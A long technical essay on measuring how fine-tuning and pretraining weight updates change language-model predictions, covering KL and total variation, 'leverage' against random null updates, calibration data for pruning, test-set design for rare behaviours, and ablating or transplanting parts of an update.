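A classifier is the natural choice for behaviours without a correct answer, such as politeness or refusing a request. It responds only to what it was built to detect, which separates the behaviour from other changes, but its errors limit what it can measure. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of ordinary outputs and the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of all outputs, it produces about 20 false alarms for each true case. Removing the part of the weight update responsible for the behaviour would then hardly change the number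 of flagged outputs.

The same KL can also correspond to very different rates of changed predictions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared each of 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models with its original on the same text, and measured how often the most likely next token differed. The share of changed tokens grew roughly as the square root of KL, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At a KL of 0.01, that is 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens.

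Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 at one token and 0 at the other 99. Both average 0.01. But in the first text the update could change the model's choice at any token where the top candidates are nearly tied, while in the second it can change only one choice. Mathematics problems resemble the second text, since the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

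Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, largely avoids this. In Felicio's data, the share of changed tokens divided by the total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. At any single token, the model's first choice can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the original probabilities of its first and second choices. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the total variation must be at least 0.15.

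Felicio found that, within one model and one text, KL put only 0.2% of pairs of copies in the wrong order, compared with 11% when the copies came from different models and texts. KL is therefore fine for comparing candidate parts of one delta on one test set, but a KL tolerance that worked on one kind of text should not be reused on another. The near-constant ratio for total variation may not hold for deltas. The outputs of most of Felicio's compressed models moved much as they would under random noise, and Felicio warns that fine-tuning needs a separate check.

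Neither measure of divergence predicts skill. Felicio pruned one 4-billion-parameter model in two ways that gave the same KL divergence on grade-school mathematics and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which selects weights by both their size and their input activations, raised it by 4.8 points.

### The same delta on different text

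How much a delta appears to matter also depends on the text. Shiromani measured the leverage of the deltas between the last checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage and checkpoints about 30,000 to a million steps earlier. A random change of the same size has a leverage of 1. The deltas had a leverage of 0.6 to 1.5 on prose and 0.6 to 25 on mathematics and code.

The shortest stretch of pretraining, about 31,000 steps, had a leverage of 1.3 on web pages, 0.8 on chat, 3.8 on code and 25 on competition mathematics. On a short file of mathematics problems written out in plain words, it was only 1.2, so even "mathematics" is too broad a label for a test set. Over all the mixed text, the leverage was 12 calculated from the mean effect per position and 0.9 calculated from the median. The two differ because a few positions account for much of the effect. In these stretches of pretraining,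 the top 1% of positions accounted for 21% to 72% of the total effect, compared with 20% for random changes.

The choice of text can reverse a comparison between two deltas. The table shows the leverage of four released deltas on two short texts.

| Training stage | Mathematics in plain words | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4,356 | 235 |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on general tasks | 2,844 | 802 |
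| Tülu 3, RLVR | 1,476 | 112 |
| Olmo 3, SFT for the Instruct model | 5.1 | 10 |

Both Olmo 3 reinforcement learning runs started from the same base model. The run on mathematics is more consequential than the other run on mathematics problems, but less consequential on Wikipedia text. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because the mathematics file contains only ten problems and the Wikipedia sample about 1,500 tokens. When a few positions account for much of the effect, another sample of the same kind of text could give a noticeably different value. Shiromani repeated the random weight changes, which measures the uncertainty in the baseline but not that from the choice of text.

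### Rare behaviours

A random sample of prompts can miss a behaviour altogether. Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves strangely on 1 prompt in 1,000, perhaps because its training data contained an unusual phrase. The probability that 300 random prompts include no such case is

(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If a behaviour occurs on 1 in 1,000 prompts, an investigator who tests 300 random prompts will see no case of it about three times out of four. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes about 3,000 prompts. Estimating even roughly whether an edit made the behaviour less common takes about 30 cases, which requires about 30,000 prompts. If none of 300 random prompts produces the behaviour, it could still occur on up to about 1% of prompts, at the 95% confidence level.

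A larger sample does not help if the investigator looks only at an average. Removing the part of the delta that causes the behaviour would change a score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If all outputs were of similar length, even a large KL of 5 at every token of the affected outputs would add only about 0.005 to the mean KL. With ordinary tolerances, the investigator would judge the part inert however many prompts they used, just as the pair (2.5, −2.5) seemed inert when 1 input in 1,000 was (1, 0).

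Testing suspected triggers separately from random prompts is much more efficient. If 30% of a set of suspicious prompts set off the behaviour, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one that does. But this works only for triggers that someone has thought of. A report of a negative result on random prompts should therefore give the sample size and the highest rate of the behaviour that the result doesn't rule out.

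### Data for selecting the weights

Inputs also matter earlier, when a method uses them to decide which weights to keep. Most of the evidence comes from pruning whole models, which sets weights to zero, whereas pruning a delta returns them to their base values. The selection problem is similar, though, because both can rank weights by their effect on a sample of text, called calibration data. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) notes that rankings based on the network's internal signals inherit the biases of that sample, so it compares each unit's rank on two different samples and groups units by how stable their ranks are.

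Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested how much the choice of dataset affects which weights are selected as the source of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They ran published selection methods on each of ten safety datasets, then divided the number of weights selected with all ten datasets by the number selected with at least one. This overlap was 0.28 to 0.46 when the method scored each weight by its effect on the loss, and 0.55 to 0.72 when it used Wanda's scores.

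These overlaps are far above chance, but they are low enough that the data could still influence the result a lot. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. One test used a method that selects whole rows or columns of the weight matrices, after excluding weights that also mattered for ordinary requests. Adding one of the nine datasets last reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, whereas adding the dataset from the different source last reduced it by 23.7%. Resampling from one source can therefore make a selection look more stable than it is.

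Excluding the weights that mattered for ordinary requests lowered the overlap between the selections considerably, from 0.29 to 0.18 in one model. This suggests that the selections overlapped partly because they shared weights used for general language processing.

Li and colleagues also tested a method that selects entries of the LoRA factors B and A, and for one model the overlap was only 0.01. That figure is harder to interpret because the method trains new factors on each dataset, and different factors can have the same product. More generally, a low overlap shows that the data changed the selection, but not that any of the selections was wrong. Deltas with no shared entries can work equally well, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do in the two-weight model. Finding out whether two selections are equivalent would require testing each on the other's data.

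In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of models pruned with different calibration texts. They removed 60% of the prunable weights each time, then divided the pruned model's score by the original model's. The table gives these ratios as percentages for Qwen2.5-7B pruned with Wanda.

| Calibration text | General language | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
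|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 63.9 | 89.6 | 8.7 | 28.2 |
| Mathematics (MetaMath) | 54.8 | 89.3 | 34.5 | 52.9 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 63.4 | 88.9 | 46.1 | 47.7 |

The three pruned models score nearly the same on common-sense tests, but on code one keeps almost half of the original score and another less than a tenth. Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps, so these differences come entirely from which weights it removed. Xu and colleagues report an even larger contrast with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to fit the calibration text. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, switching the calibration text from web pages to the equal mix raised the retained share of the original code score from 0.4% to 52.3%, while average common-sense accuracy varied by only 2.85 points across the texts they compared.

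Testing several skills can still miss the effect of the calibration text if the investigator averages the scores. With Wanda on the Llama model, four calibration texts gave averages over all four skills within 0.9 points of each other, but the scores differed by 7.2 points on general language, 7.1 on code and 5.7 on mathematics. Opposite changes can therefore cancel in an average, but all four pruned models kept less than 9% of their code score, so this is little evidence about lightly pruned models. The choice of text also matters less when pruning is lighter. With SparseGPT on the Llama model, the advantage of the equal mix over web pages was 4.6 points at 30% pruning and 18.8 at 60%. I expect the selection data for deltas, too, to matter most when a method keeps only a small part of the delta.

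The choice of calibration text hardly affects scores on some tasks. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found large differences on sentiment classification and one set of science questions, but only small ones on recognizing paraphrases and another set of science questions. The paper suggests that the stable tasks depend on more general patterns. A task can also look stable because every pruned model scores at chance, so it is worth ruling this out before using the task to show that a selection is robust.

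### Designing the test set

A test set for a weight update should contain several groups of inputs, with a separate result for each. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the groups might be as follows.

| Group | Possible contents | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | New problems of the kind used in training | Fine-tuned |
| Shifted versions | The same problems reworded, translated or given larger numbers | Fine-tuned |
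| Unrelated skills | Code, factual questions, following instructions | Base where fine-tuning did damage, otherwise fine-tuned |
| Safety behaviour | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Base and fine-tuned |
| Suspected triggers | Odd phrases, formats or topics found in the training data | Fine-tuned |

Like the input (1, 0), the shifted versions can expose differences that the training inputs cannot. Safety needs its own group because accuracy benchmarks rarely contain harmful requests, and compression can change how a model handles them. Without the harmless lookalikes, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

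Each group of questions has to be large enough for its tolerance. Suppose removing part of a delta flips 5% of the answers to 300 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. That is 15 flips, and chance alone would typically change the number of correct answers by about four (the square root of 15), or 1.3 percentage points. A tolerance of three points is then reasonable, but one point is too small. With 2,000 questions and the same flip rate, the chance movement falls to 0.5 points. This calculation requires both models to answer the same questions, which also lets you list the individual flips.

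Every group also needs held-out inputs that are not used to choose the weights, the tolerance or how much of the delta to keep. A random split protects against overfitting to particular questions but not against dependence on their source, so some of the held-out inputs should come from sources or tasks that the selection never used. Xu and colleagues did this with a second set of benchmarks that shared no task with their calibration data or main tests. With SparseGPT on the Llama model, the equal mix still did better, keeping 64.4% of the original scores on average, compared with 56.6% for the mathematics text and 44.4% for web pages.

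Felicio wrote down predictions about KL and total variation before creating a held-out set of Python programs, then tested eight of the original models on it. The ratio of changed tokens to total variation stayed within its predicted range for all eight. Felicio also predicted that different compression methods would follow the same KL curve on the new programs. That prediction failed for all eight models, although on the original texts the methods had stayed within 5.5% of a shared curve on average.

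## Comparing an update with random changes of the same size

Suppose a delta shifts a model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.01 per token on the chosen test set. Training may have found weight changes that matter, or any weight change of that size might have shifted the predictions about as much. Telling these apart requires comparing the delta with a null update, a random weight change that matches it in size or some other property. Other statistics need the same comparison. For example, Altaf found that post-training changed a rank statistic of Qwen3-0.6B's weights by only 0.13%. A random update of the same size changed the statistic by only 0.5% but ruined the model, so a small change in this statistic is not good evidence that post-training is superficial.

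### Building a null update

Shiromani uses three kinds of null update. In the table, a tensor is one of the arrays, mostly matrices, that hold a network's weights.

| Null update | Construction | What it shares with the delta | Average Fisher form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Draw every entry from one bell curve, then rescale the whole | Total length | ‖Δ‖² × average Fᵢᵢ |
| Profile | Draw Gaussian entries, then rescale each tensor separately | Length within each tensor | Sum over tensors of (squared length × average Fᵢᵢ) |
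| Sign-flip | Keep the size of every entry and give it a random sign | Size of every entry | Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ² |

The last column comes from writing the Fisher form as a sum over single weights plus a sum over pairs:

ΔᵀFΔ = Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ.

Fᵢᵢ measures how sensitive the predictions are to weight i alone. Fᵢⱼ is positive if changes of the same sign to weights i and j reinforce each other, and negative if they cancel. With random signs, each product ΔᵢΔⱼ is positive as often as negative, so the sum over pairs averages to zero.

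To find a delta's leverage ρ, Shiromani computes its Fisher form at the starting checkpoint on a fixed text, computes the same form for several Gaussian nulls at the same checkpoint and on the same text, and divides the first by the average of the others. A second ratio, ρ_sign, uses the sign-flip null instead:

ρ = ΔᵀFΔ / (‖Δ‖² × average Fᵢᵢ),

ρ_sign = ΔᵀFΔ / Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ².

A leverage of 100 means the delta moves the predictions 100 times as far, in KL, as a typical random change of the same length. A handful of random draws is usually enough, because each one averages over billions of weights. At 11 of 16 starting checkpoints, the Gaussian draws varied by 1% to 3%. At two others, a few positions in the chat text dominated the result and the draws varied by 36% and 56%, so Shiromani used 24 draws there instead of six.

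Applying a small fraction of the delta and measuring the KL divergence directly can overstate the delta's effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, the measured divergence stops falling at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per token, however small the fraction. Dividing that floor by the square of a tiny displacement made one delta look 72 times more consequential than it was.

The two-weight model shows what ρ_sign adds. In this model, the entries of F are average products of the inputs. Suppose x₁² and x₂² both average 1, but x₁ and x₂ usually have opposite signs, so that x₁x₂ averages −0.9. Then F = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]], and a delta (a, b) has the Fisher form a² + b² − 1.8ab.

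| Delta | Fisher form | Average over random signs | ρ_sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |

The two deltas have entries of the same size, but (1, −1) has 19 times the effect of (1, 1). The inputs usually have opposite signs, so the contributions of 1 and −1 add up, while those of 1 and 1 mostly cancel. Gaussian nulls of the same length also have an average effect of 2, so ρ equals ρ_sign here.

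The two ratios differ when some weights are more sensitive than others. If F had 1.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the delta (1, 0) would have a Fisher form of 1.8 whatever its sign, so ρ_sign would be 1. But a Gaussian null of length 1 would have an average Fisher form of 1, so the leverage would be 1.8, because the delta changes only the more sensitive weight. Shiromani measures this effect within tensors by dividing the sign-flip average by the profile average, and calls the result magnitude alignment.

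ρ_sign also has a ceiling. It cannot exceed the number of non-zero entries in the delta, and it gets there only if every pair of changes reinforces fully. A ρ_sign of 1,000 therefore requires at least a thousand weights working together.

Many papers, including *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026), use only the diagonal entries Fᵢᵢ because the full matrix is too large to store. The diagonal gives (1, −1) and (1, 1) the same form, 2. *MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, divides a diagonal Fisher form by its Gaussian average, so its ratio depends on whether an update falls on sensitive weights but not on whether the entries reinforce each other. Across about 40 checkpoints for each of three model sizes, the ratio still correlated with the loss of general skills at 0.56 to 0.82, compared with 0.02 to 0.34 for the update's squared length. The test favoured the ratio because the examples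 used to estimate F came from the same five benchmarks used to measure that loss.

### Leverage of released checkpoints

Shiromani measured the stages of three openly released model families, Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, on a mixture of web, chat, mathematics and code text.

| Training stage | Number of deltas | Distance moved (% of weight norm) | Leverage | ρ_sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 2 | 37–38 | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
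| SFT | 2 | 15–16 | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| RLVR from the base model | 5 | 0.06–0.15 | 388–1,508 | 354–1,226 |
| RLVR after DPO | 3 | 0.07–0.11 | 410–665 | 264–533 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.04–0.14 | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |

The pretraining deltas had no more effect than random changes of the same length, although leverage depends on the type of text. Among the DPO deltas, leverage was 378 for Zephyr, 3,304 and 6,165 for the two Olmo 3 models, and 22,570 for Tülu 3. The training method alone is therefore a poor guide to a delta's leverage.

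In the post-training deltas, most of the leverage comes from how the entries combine. Giving the entries of Tülu 3's DPO delta random signs would cut its Fisher form by a factor of nearly 10,000, although every weight would still move by the same amount. The magnitude alignment of post-training deltas was much smaller, at 0.8 to 5.3, and storage may have inflated the highest values. When Shiromani zeroed more of the smallest entries in the Tülu 3 delta, raising the share of zeros from 76% to 92%, the delta's magnitude alignment rose from 2.2 to 5.3 while its leverage fell by only 10%. Picking out the relevant entries one at a time is therefore likely to be difficult, because an entry's effect depends largely on the other entries.

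Leverage is the effect per unit of squared length, so a short update can have high leverage but a small total effect. The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct moved the weights 183 times as far as the DPO stage that followed. If random changes matter equally at the two starting points, that distance alone would give SFT about 33,600 times the Fisher form of DPO. The DPO stage had about 1,080 times the leverage, so SFT had roughly 30 times the total effect. This estimate is rough because the quadratic approximation is poor for a delta as long as the SFT one.

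### How leverage changes during training

SFT moved the weights much further than DPO, so the results in the earlier table could partly reflect distance rather than the kind of training. To separate the two, Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with fp32 master weights for 600 steps and measured leverage during training. The table below compares the checkpoints at steps 50 and 600.

| Method and learning rate | Distance moved (% of weight norm) | Leverage |
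|---|---|---|
| SFT, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.024 → 0.13 | 267 → 35 |
| SFT, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 → 3.7 | 21 → 6.7 |
| DPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 → 0.032 | 728 → 509 |
| DPO, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.91 → 3.0 | 65 → 25 |

SFT also had a leverage in the hundreds while its delta was small. When both methods had moved the weights by about 0.1%, DPO's leverage was only two to four times that of SFT. Much of the gap in leverage between the released SFT and DPO deltas therefore comes from how far each stage moved the weights.

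Leverage fell roughly as a power of distance, with exponents of 1.0 to 1.4 for SFT and 0.4 to 0.8 for DPO across three learning rates. In the extreme case where a model learns a behaviour at once and then only accumulates inert drift at right angles to what it has learned, the Fisher form would stay constant while the squared length grew. The exponent would then be 2, and doubling the distance would divide the leverage by four. With an exponent of 1.3, doubling the distance divides the leverage by about 2.5, and the Fisher form still grows by a factor of 1.6. Later movement in these runs therefore changed the predictions less than early movement did, but it still changed them. A growing share of drift could explain the decline, and so could useful training that makes its largest changes to the predictions first.

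Not every run lost leverage. In three short runs of GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, leverage stayed between 200 and 320. It also stayed flat or rose in runs using a version of DPO that averages log probabilities over each answer's length, if the rest of the recipe was plain.

Leverage did fall in the released DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, which uses this loss in a different recipe. In Shiromani's two repeats of the stage, it fell from about 3,300 to 1,447 and 1,504, close to the released model's 1,452. A plain DPO recipe from the same starting point had a leverage of only 237 to 311 at nearly the same distance, about a fifth of the repeats' value. Adding only the length-averaged loss or only the released preference data to the plain recipe barely changed this. Shiromani then replaced one part of the released recipe at a time and compared leverage at equal distances. Using the ordinary DPO loss lowered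 it by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3, and using other preference data lowered it by a factor of 1.8. In another test, at a constant learning rate, the released loss and data gave high leverage only with the recipe's batch size of 128.

With the length-averaged loss, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 increased the leverage from about 500 to 2,236 at the same distance. The same increase in batch size made almost no difference with the ordinary DPO loss on the smaller Qwen model. So the higher leverage can't be explained entirely by larger batches averaging out mini-batch noise and leaving less drift in the delta.

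### The noisy quadratic model

It is odd that hundreds of thousands of steps of pretraining should add up to a change no more consequential than a random one. Shiromani explains it with a noisy quadratic model of training, which assumes that

- the weights are close to a minimum, where the loss is quadratic and its curvature equals F,
- the noise in a mini-batch gradient has covariance F/B, where B is the batch size,
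- the optimizer is plain gradient descent with a fixed step size η,
- training has gone on long enough for the fluctuations to settle.

Consider one direction in which the loss has curvature λ. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηλ) and adds noise of variance η²λ/B. The variance v of that distance is steady when the shrinking and the noise balance:

v = (1 − ηλ)² v + η²λ/B.

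For small steps this gives 2ηλv ≈ η²λ/B, so the curvature λ cancels and v ≈ η/(2B). Noise is larger in sensitive directions, but the gradient also pulls the weights back harder there, so the weights fluctuate equally in every direction. The difference between two checkpoints far enough apart therefore has no preferred direction, and its leverage is 1 whatever the step size or batch size.

When checkpoints are close together, the weights change more along directions of high curvature. For a gap of w steps, the average squared change along a direction with curvature λ is (η/B)(1 − e^(−ηwλ)), which reaches its final value sooner where λ is large. With only two directions, of curvature 1 and 0.01, the leverage is 1.95 when ηw = 1, because almost all the movement is in the high-curvature direction. It falls to 1.22 when ηw = 100 and to 1.00 when ηw = 1,000.

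The measurements on prose follow this pattern. In Olmo 3, leverage was 3.9 to 15, depending on the text, for checkpoints 814 steps apart, and levelled off near 1 at a gap of about 30,000 steps. In Pythia-1.4B, an older open model, it fell from 5.0 at a gap of 1,000 steps to 1.1 at 8,000. The speed of the decline is weaker evidence for the theoretical model because it depends on the distribution of curvatures, which Shiromani fitted rather than measured.

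Some observations don't fit this model. Fluctuations with no preferred direction would give a leverage of 1 on every text, but leverage on mathematics and code often remained above 1 even at long gaps. This suggests that pretraining was still making systematic progress there. The model also predicts that the distance between checkpoints grows as the square root of the gap, an exponent of 0.5. Measured exponents were 0.35 to 0.42 at short gaps, and a version of the model with a limited number of directions gives 0.42 to 0.44. Beyond 400,000 steps, the distance grew in proportion to the gap, probably because the earlier checkpoints came from a period with a higher learning rate. F also doesn't stay fixed, since the same Pythia delta had 3.5 to 5.6 times as much leverage when measured at its later end as at its earlier one.

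Another difficulty is that language models are usually trained with Adam. Adding Adam's rescaling to the model shifts the predicted fluctuations toward insensitive weights, so long gaps should have a leverage of 1 or less and a magnitude alignment below 1. Pythia fits this prediction, with a leverage of 0.58 at 16,000 steps and a magnitude alignment of about 0.3. Olmo 3 does not fit it, with a magnitude alignment of 1.1 to 1.5 at gaps of 100,000 steps or more.

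A typical fine-tuning run violates the model's assumptions more seriously, because it starts away from the minimum of its new loss and ends early. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that consecutive fine-tuning updates are strongly aligned, with a mean cosine of 0.87 to 0.89, and interprets this as a sign of directed motion. But momentum alone could produce a similar number. Adam usually steps along a running average of gradients that keeps 90% of its previous value. Even if the gradients are completely random, successive averages have a correlation of 0.9.

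The short-gap result also makes leverage harder to interpret in fine-tuning. In a brief run, mini-batch noise lies mostly in sensitive directions and has a leverage above 1. A delta with high leverage is therefore unlike a Gaussian change, but it may still contain training noise. Altaf similarly warns that, for rank statistics, beating a Gaussian baseline is necessary but not sufficient.

### Damage from random updates

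Leverage describes small movements around the starting weights. Altaf tested full-sized random updates on Qwen3-0.6B, whose post-training had changed the attention and feed-forward matrices by 12.7% of their size. For each of these matrices, Altaf drew a Gaussian matrix, scaled it to the length of the real update and added it to the base model. Altaf then evaluated the resulting models on the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set.

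| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Accuracy on finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain text | 59.5% | 63% |
| Base + random update | Plain text | 4.1–5.8% | 7–8% |
| Base + real update | Plain text | 19.9% | 42% |
| Released post-trained model | Chat | 64.5% | 66% |
| Released post-trained model + random update | Chat | 11.9% | 28% |

One of the random updates had the real update's singular values but random directions. It scored 5.8%, so matching the singular values did not help without the real update's directions. The last column matters because many of the damaged models' answers hit a length limit, but even the finished answers were mostly wrong.

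The real update also needs a fair test. It scored only 19.9% with the base model's plain prompt, because the post-trained model writes long, chat-style answers and 59% of them reached the length limit. That test also used the base model's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) instead of the post-trained ones. With its own prompt format and embeddings, the same update produces a working assistant.

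At least for this model and task, this rules out the possibility that independent Gaussian noise makes up 90% of the real update's squared length. Such noise would be 95% as long as the whole update, and a random change of almost that size reduced accuracy to about 5%. The rest of the update could not repair this damage unless training had adjusted it to the noise, and noise that training has corrected is no longer equally strong in every direction.

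Leverage alone would not have excluded this account. If noise with a leverage of 1 makes up a share f of the squared length, and the rest has leverage ρ_S, the total is on average

ρ = f + (1 − f) ρ_S.

With f = 0.9 and the released SFT leverage of about 5.5, ρ_S is 46, an ordinary value for a shorter SFT delta.

The update could still contain a smaller amount of noise. If noise made up 1% of the update's squared length, it would be a tenth as long as the update, and its Fisher form would be a hundredth of the full-sized random update's. Altaf tested only random updates the same size as the real one, so we don't know how large the noise must be to cause damage.

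The argument also fails for short deltas. The DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B moved the weights by 0.085%, about 1/150 of the change in Altaf's experiment. If the two models are equally sensitive, the Fisher form for a random change of that length would be about 1/22,000 as large. Gaussian noise could therefore make up most of such a delta's squared length without visibly harming the model.

Finally, an update that differs from Gaussian noise can still contain inert drift, which can be very long if it avoids the sensitive directions. In the two-weight model with x₁ = x₂ = x, the delta (3, −2) is 96% inert by squared length, yet it changes the output by x, which is exactly right. A random delta of the same length typically moves the output up or down by 3.6 times x. The leverage of (3, −2) is about 0.08, compared with 2 for the shortest solution, (0.5, 0.5).

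Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that some random Gaussian changes to pretrained weights improve performance on a given task, and that these changes are more common around larger models. Their method, as described in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026), draws many random changes at a few preset sizes and scores each on a small set of task examples. With 5,000 draws on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, combining the answers of the best-scoring changed models was competitive with GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle.

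This doesn't conflict with Altaf's result, because a few random changes can help even if the typical one does nothing or does harm. An investigator who tries 1,000 parts of a delta and reports the best should therefore compare it with the best of 1,000 random changes, since the average random change is too easy to beat.

### Leverage and behaviour

Leverage does not indicate which behaviour a delta produces. The Fisher form is the same for Δ and −Δ, so if Δ makes a model more polite and −Δ makes it ruder, both have the same leverage. Leverage also reflects changes in style as well as skill.

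In Altaf's experiment, a large effect on predictions did not always mean a large loss of skill. The base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 18.1. The random updates raised it to 33.1 and the real update raised it to 50.1, but only the random updates destroyed the model's arithmetic.

Shiromani also tried to predict benchmark scores from the quadratic approximation. If the approximation still held at a delta's full length, the delta should keep its accuracy gain when stretched to 1.5 times that length. This prediction was correct for five of the eight deltas that could be tested on GSM8K, which is little better than guessing.

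We also cannot divide leverage among the parts of a delta. In the example with F = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]], the delta (1, −1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −1). Each part has a Fisher form of 1, but their sum has a Fisher form of 3.8. The remaining 1.8 comes from the two changes reinforcing each other, so it belongs to neither part alone.

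## Removing and transplanting parts of an update

To measure how the parts of a weight update reinforce or cancel each other, an investigator can build hybrid models that contain only some of the parts and test how each hybrid behaves. This takes no training, since each hybrid only combines two existing sets of weights.

### The procedure

1. Divide the delta into parts that add up to the whole. The usual parts are blocks of layers, kinds of module or single matrices. The two main kinds of module are attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and feed-forward networks (also called MLPs), which process each position separately.
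2. Add each part S to the base model and measure the behaviour (the sufficiency test).
3. Subtract each part from the fine-tuned model, which returns those weights to their base values, and measure the behaviour again (the necessity test).
4. Repeat both tests with random parts of matching size.

If f is the score on the chosen inputs and G = f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) is the gain from the whole delta, the results can be written as two shares:

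sufficiency share = [f(θ₀ + S) − f(θ₀)] / G,

necessity share = [f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀ + Δ − S)] / G.

Papers call the second step weight grafting, weight patching or layer swapping. Most of them copy the fine-tuned weights into the base model, which is the same as adding S. The two operations differ if the host has itself been fine-tuned, because copying erases the host's own delta in the replaced layers, while adding S keeps it. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses such hosts, grafting spans of layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned ones.

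Every hybrid should be tested with the same prompt format. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), which runs both tests on base and instruction-tuned models, uses the same format within each pair of models. The format should also suit the behaviour, as Altaf showed by testing a chat model's update with a plain prompt.

The weight delta is best split along functional units. A feed-forward neuron has input weights and output weights, so reverting only one set creates a neuron that neither model contains. With LoRA, splitting the product BA is better than splitting its factors.

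Dividing the update into smaller parts locates the behaviour more precisely but requires more tests. A model with 64 layers and seven matrices per layer has 448 matrices, and about 100,000 pairs of matrices that might interact. *Weight Patching* (2026) works with parts as small as single attention heads and neurons, so it first screens them with a gradient approximation, and only the parts that pass need a full test. For a small part S, the change in loss is roughly the gradient times S. The gradient at the base model estimates the effect of adding S, and the gradient at the fine-tuned model estimates the effect of removing it.

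### Redundant parts and parts that work only together

Suppose a delta has two parts, A and B. The base model scores 10 and the fine-tuned model scores 82. The table shows two possible sets of results for the hybrids.

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 10 |
| Base + A | 80 | 12 |
| Base + B | 80 | 11 |
| Base + A + B | 82 | 82 |
| Gain from A if added first | 70 | 2 |
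| Gain from A if added second | 2 | 71 |
| Average gain from A | 36 | 36.5 |

In the first case, with a tolerance of a few points, each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the second, each part is necessary but not sufficient. With only two parts, removing A from the fine-tuned model leaves the base plus B, so these four models are enough for all the tests.

The last row gives A's Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among contributors, which here is A's gain averaged over the two orders in which the parts can be added. A gets almost the same credit in both cases, although deleting it loses two points in one and 71 in the other. So we can't tell from a single attribution score whether a part is safe to delete.

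The missing information is the interaction, which is the gain from both parts together minus the sum of their separate gains:

I = f(A + B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(base).

The interaction is −68 in the first case and +69 in the second. A part's Shapley value is its gain on its own plus half the interaction, so A's value is 70 − 34 = 36 in the first case and 2 + 34.5 = 36.5 in the second.

Some apparent redundancy arises only because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. To check for this, one can convert the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), before adding the gains. If A and B contributed independently on that scale, the full model would score about 99% in the first case and 13% in the second. Both predictions are far from the actual 82%, so the scale alone does not explain these interactions.

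Redundancy is a particular problem when someone removes several parts at once. In the first case, deleting either part leaves a score of 80, so both look like drift, but deleting both returns the score to 10. If the investigator deletes one part and tests again, the other is now necessary. The order of removal therefore decides which part survives, and the surviving part is not necessarily more important.

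*Where Identity Lives* (2026) contains a milder case of overlap. It fine-tuned a model that handles images and text on the identities of particular people, then transplanted new feed-forward weights, attention weights, or both into the original model. The feed-forward weights alone gave 79% of the improvement from transplanting both, and the attention weights alone gave 58%. These shares add up to 137%, so the two parts overlap, at least on this measure. If added second, the feed-forward weights would contribute 42% and the attention weights 21%. The paper concludes that the feed-forward weights store the identities. They do have the larger effect in either order, but the attention weights are hardly incidental, since they restore more than half the improvement on their own.

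The same paper measures each layer's contribution by transplanting layers one after another, starting from the bottom of the network, and finds the largest gains in the early to middle layers. It adds layers only in this order, so if an early layer and a late layer were redundant, the early one would get nearly all the credit.

### Parts that cancel each other's drift

A part can also be necessary only because it cancels drift in another part. In the two-weight model, the delta (3, −2) gives the correct output x when both inputs are x. Splitting it by weight gives the parts (3, 0) and (0, −2), which output 3x and −2x on their own, so neither is sufficient and both are necessary. Both hybrids are further from the correct output than the base model, which outputs 0.

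Yet either weight could have supplied the whole change that the task needs. Each part consists mostly of one half of the inert pair (2.5, −2.5). Splitting the delta by weight separates the two halves, and each half then changes the output a lot. A positive necessity test therefore shows that this fine-tuned model depends on the part, but not that another solution to the task would need it.

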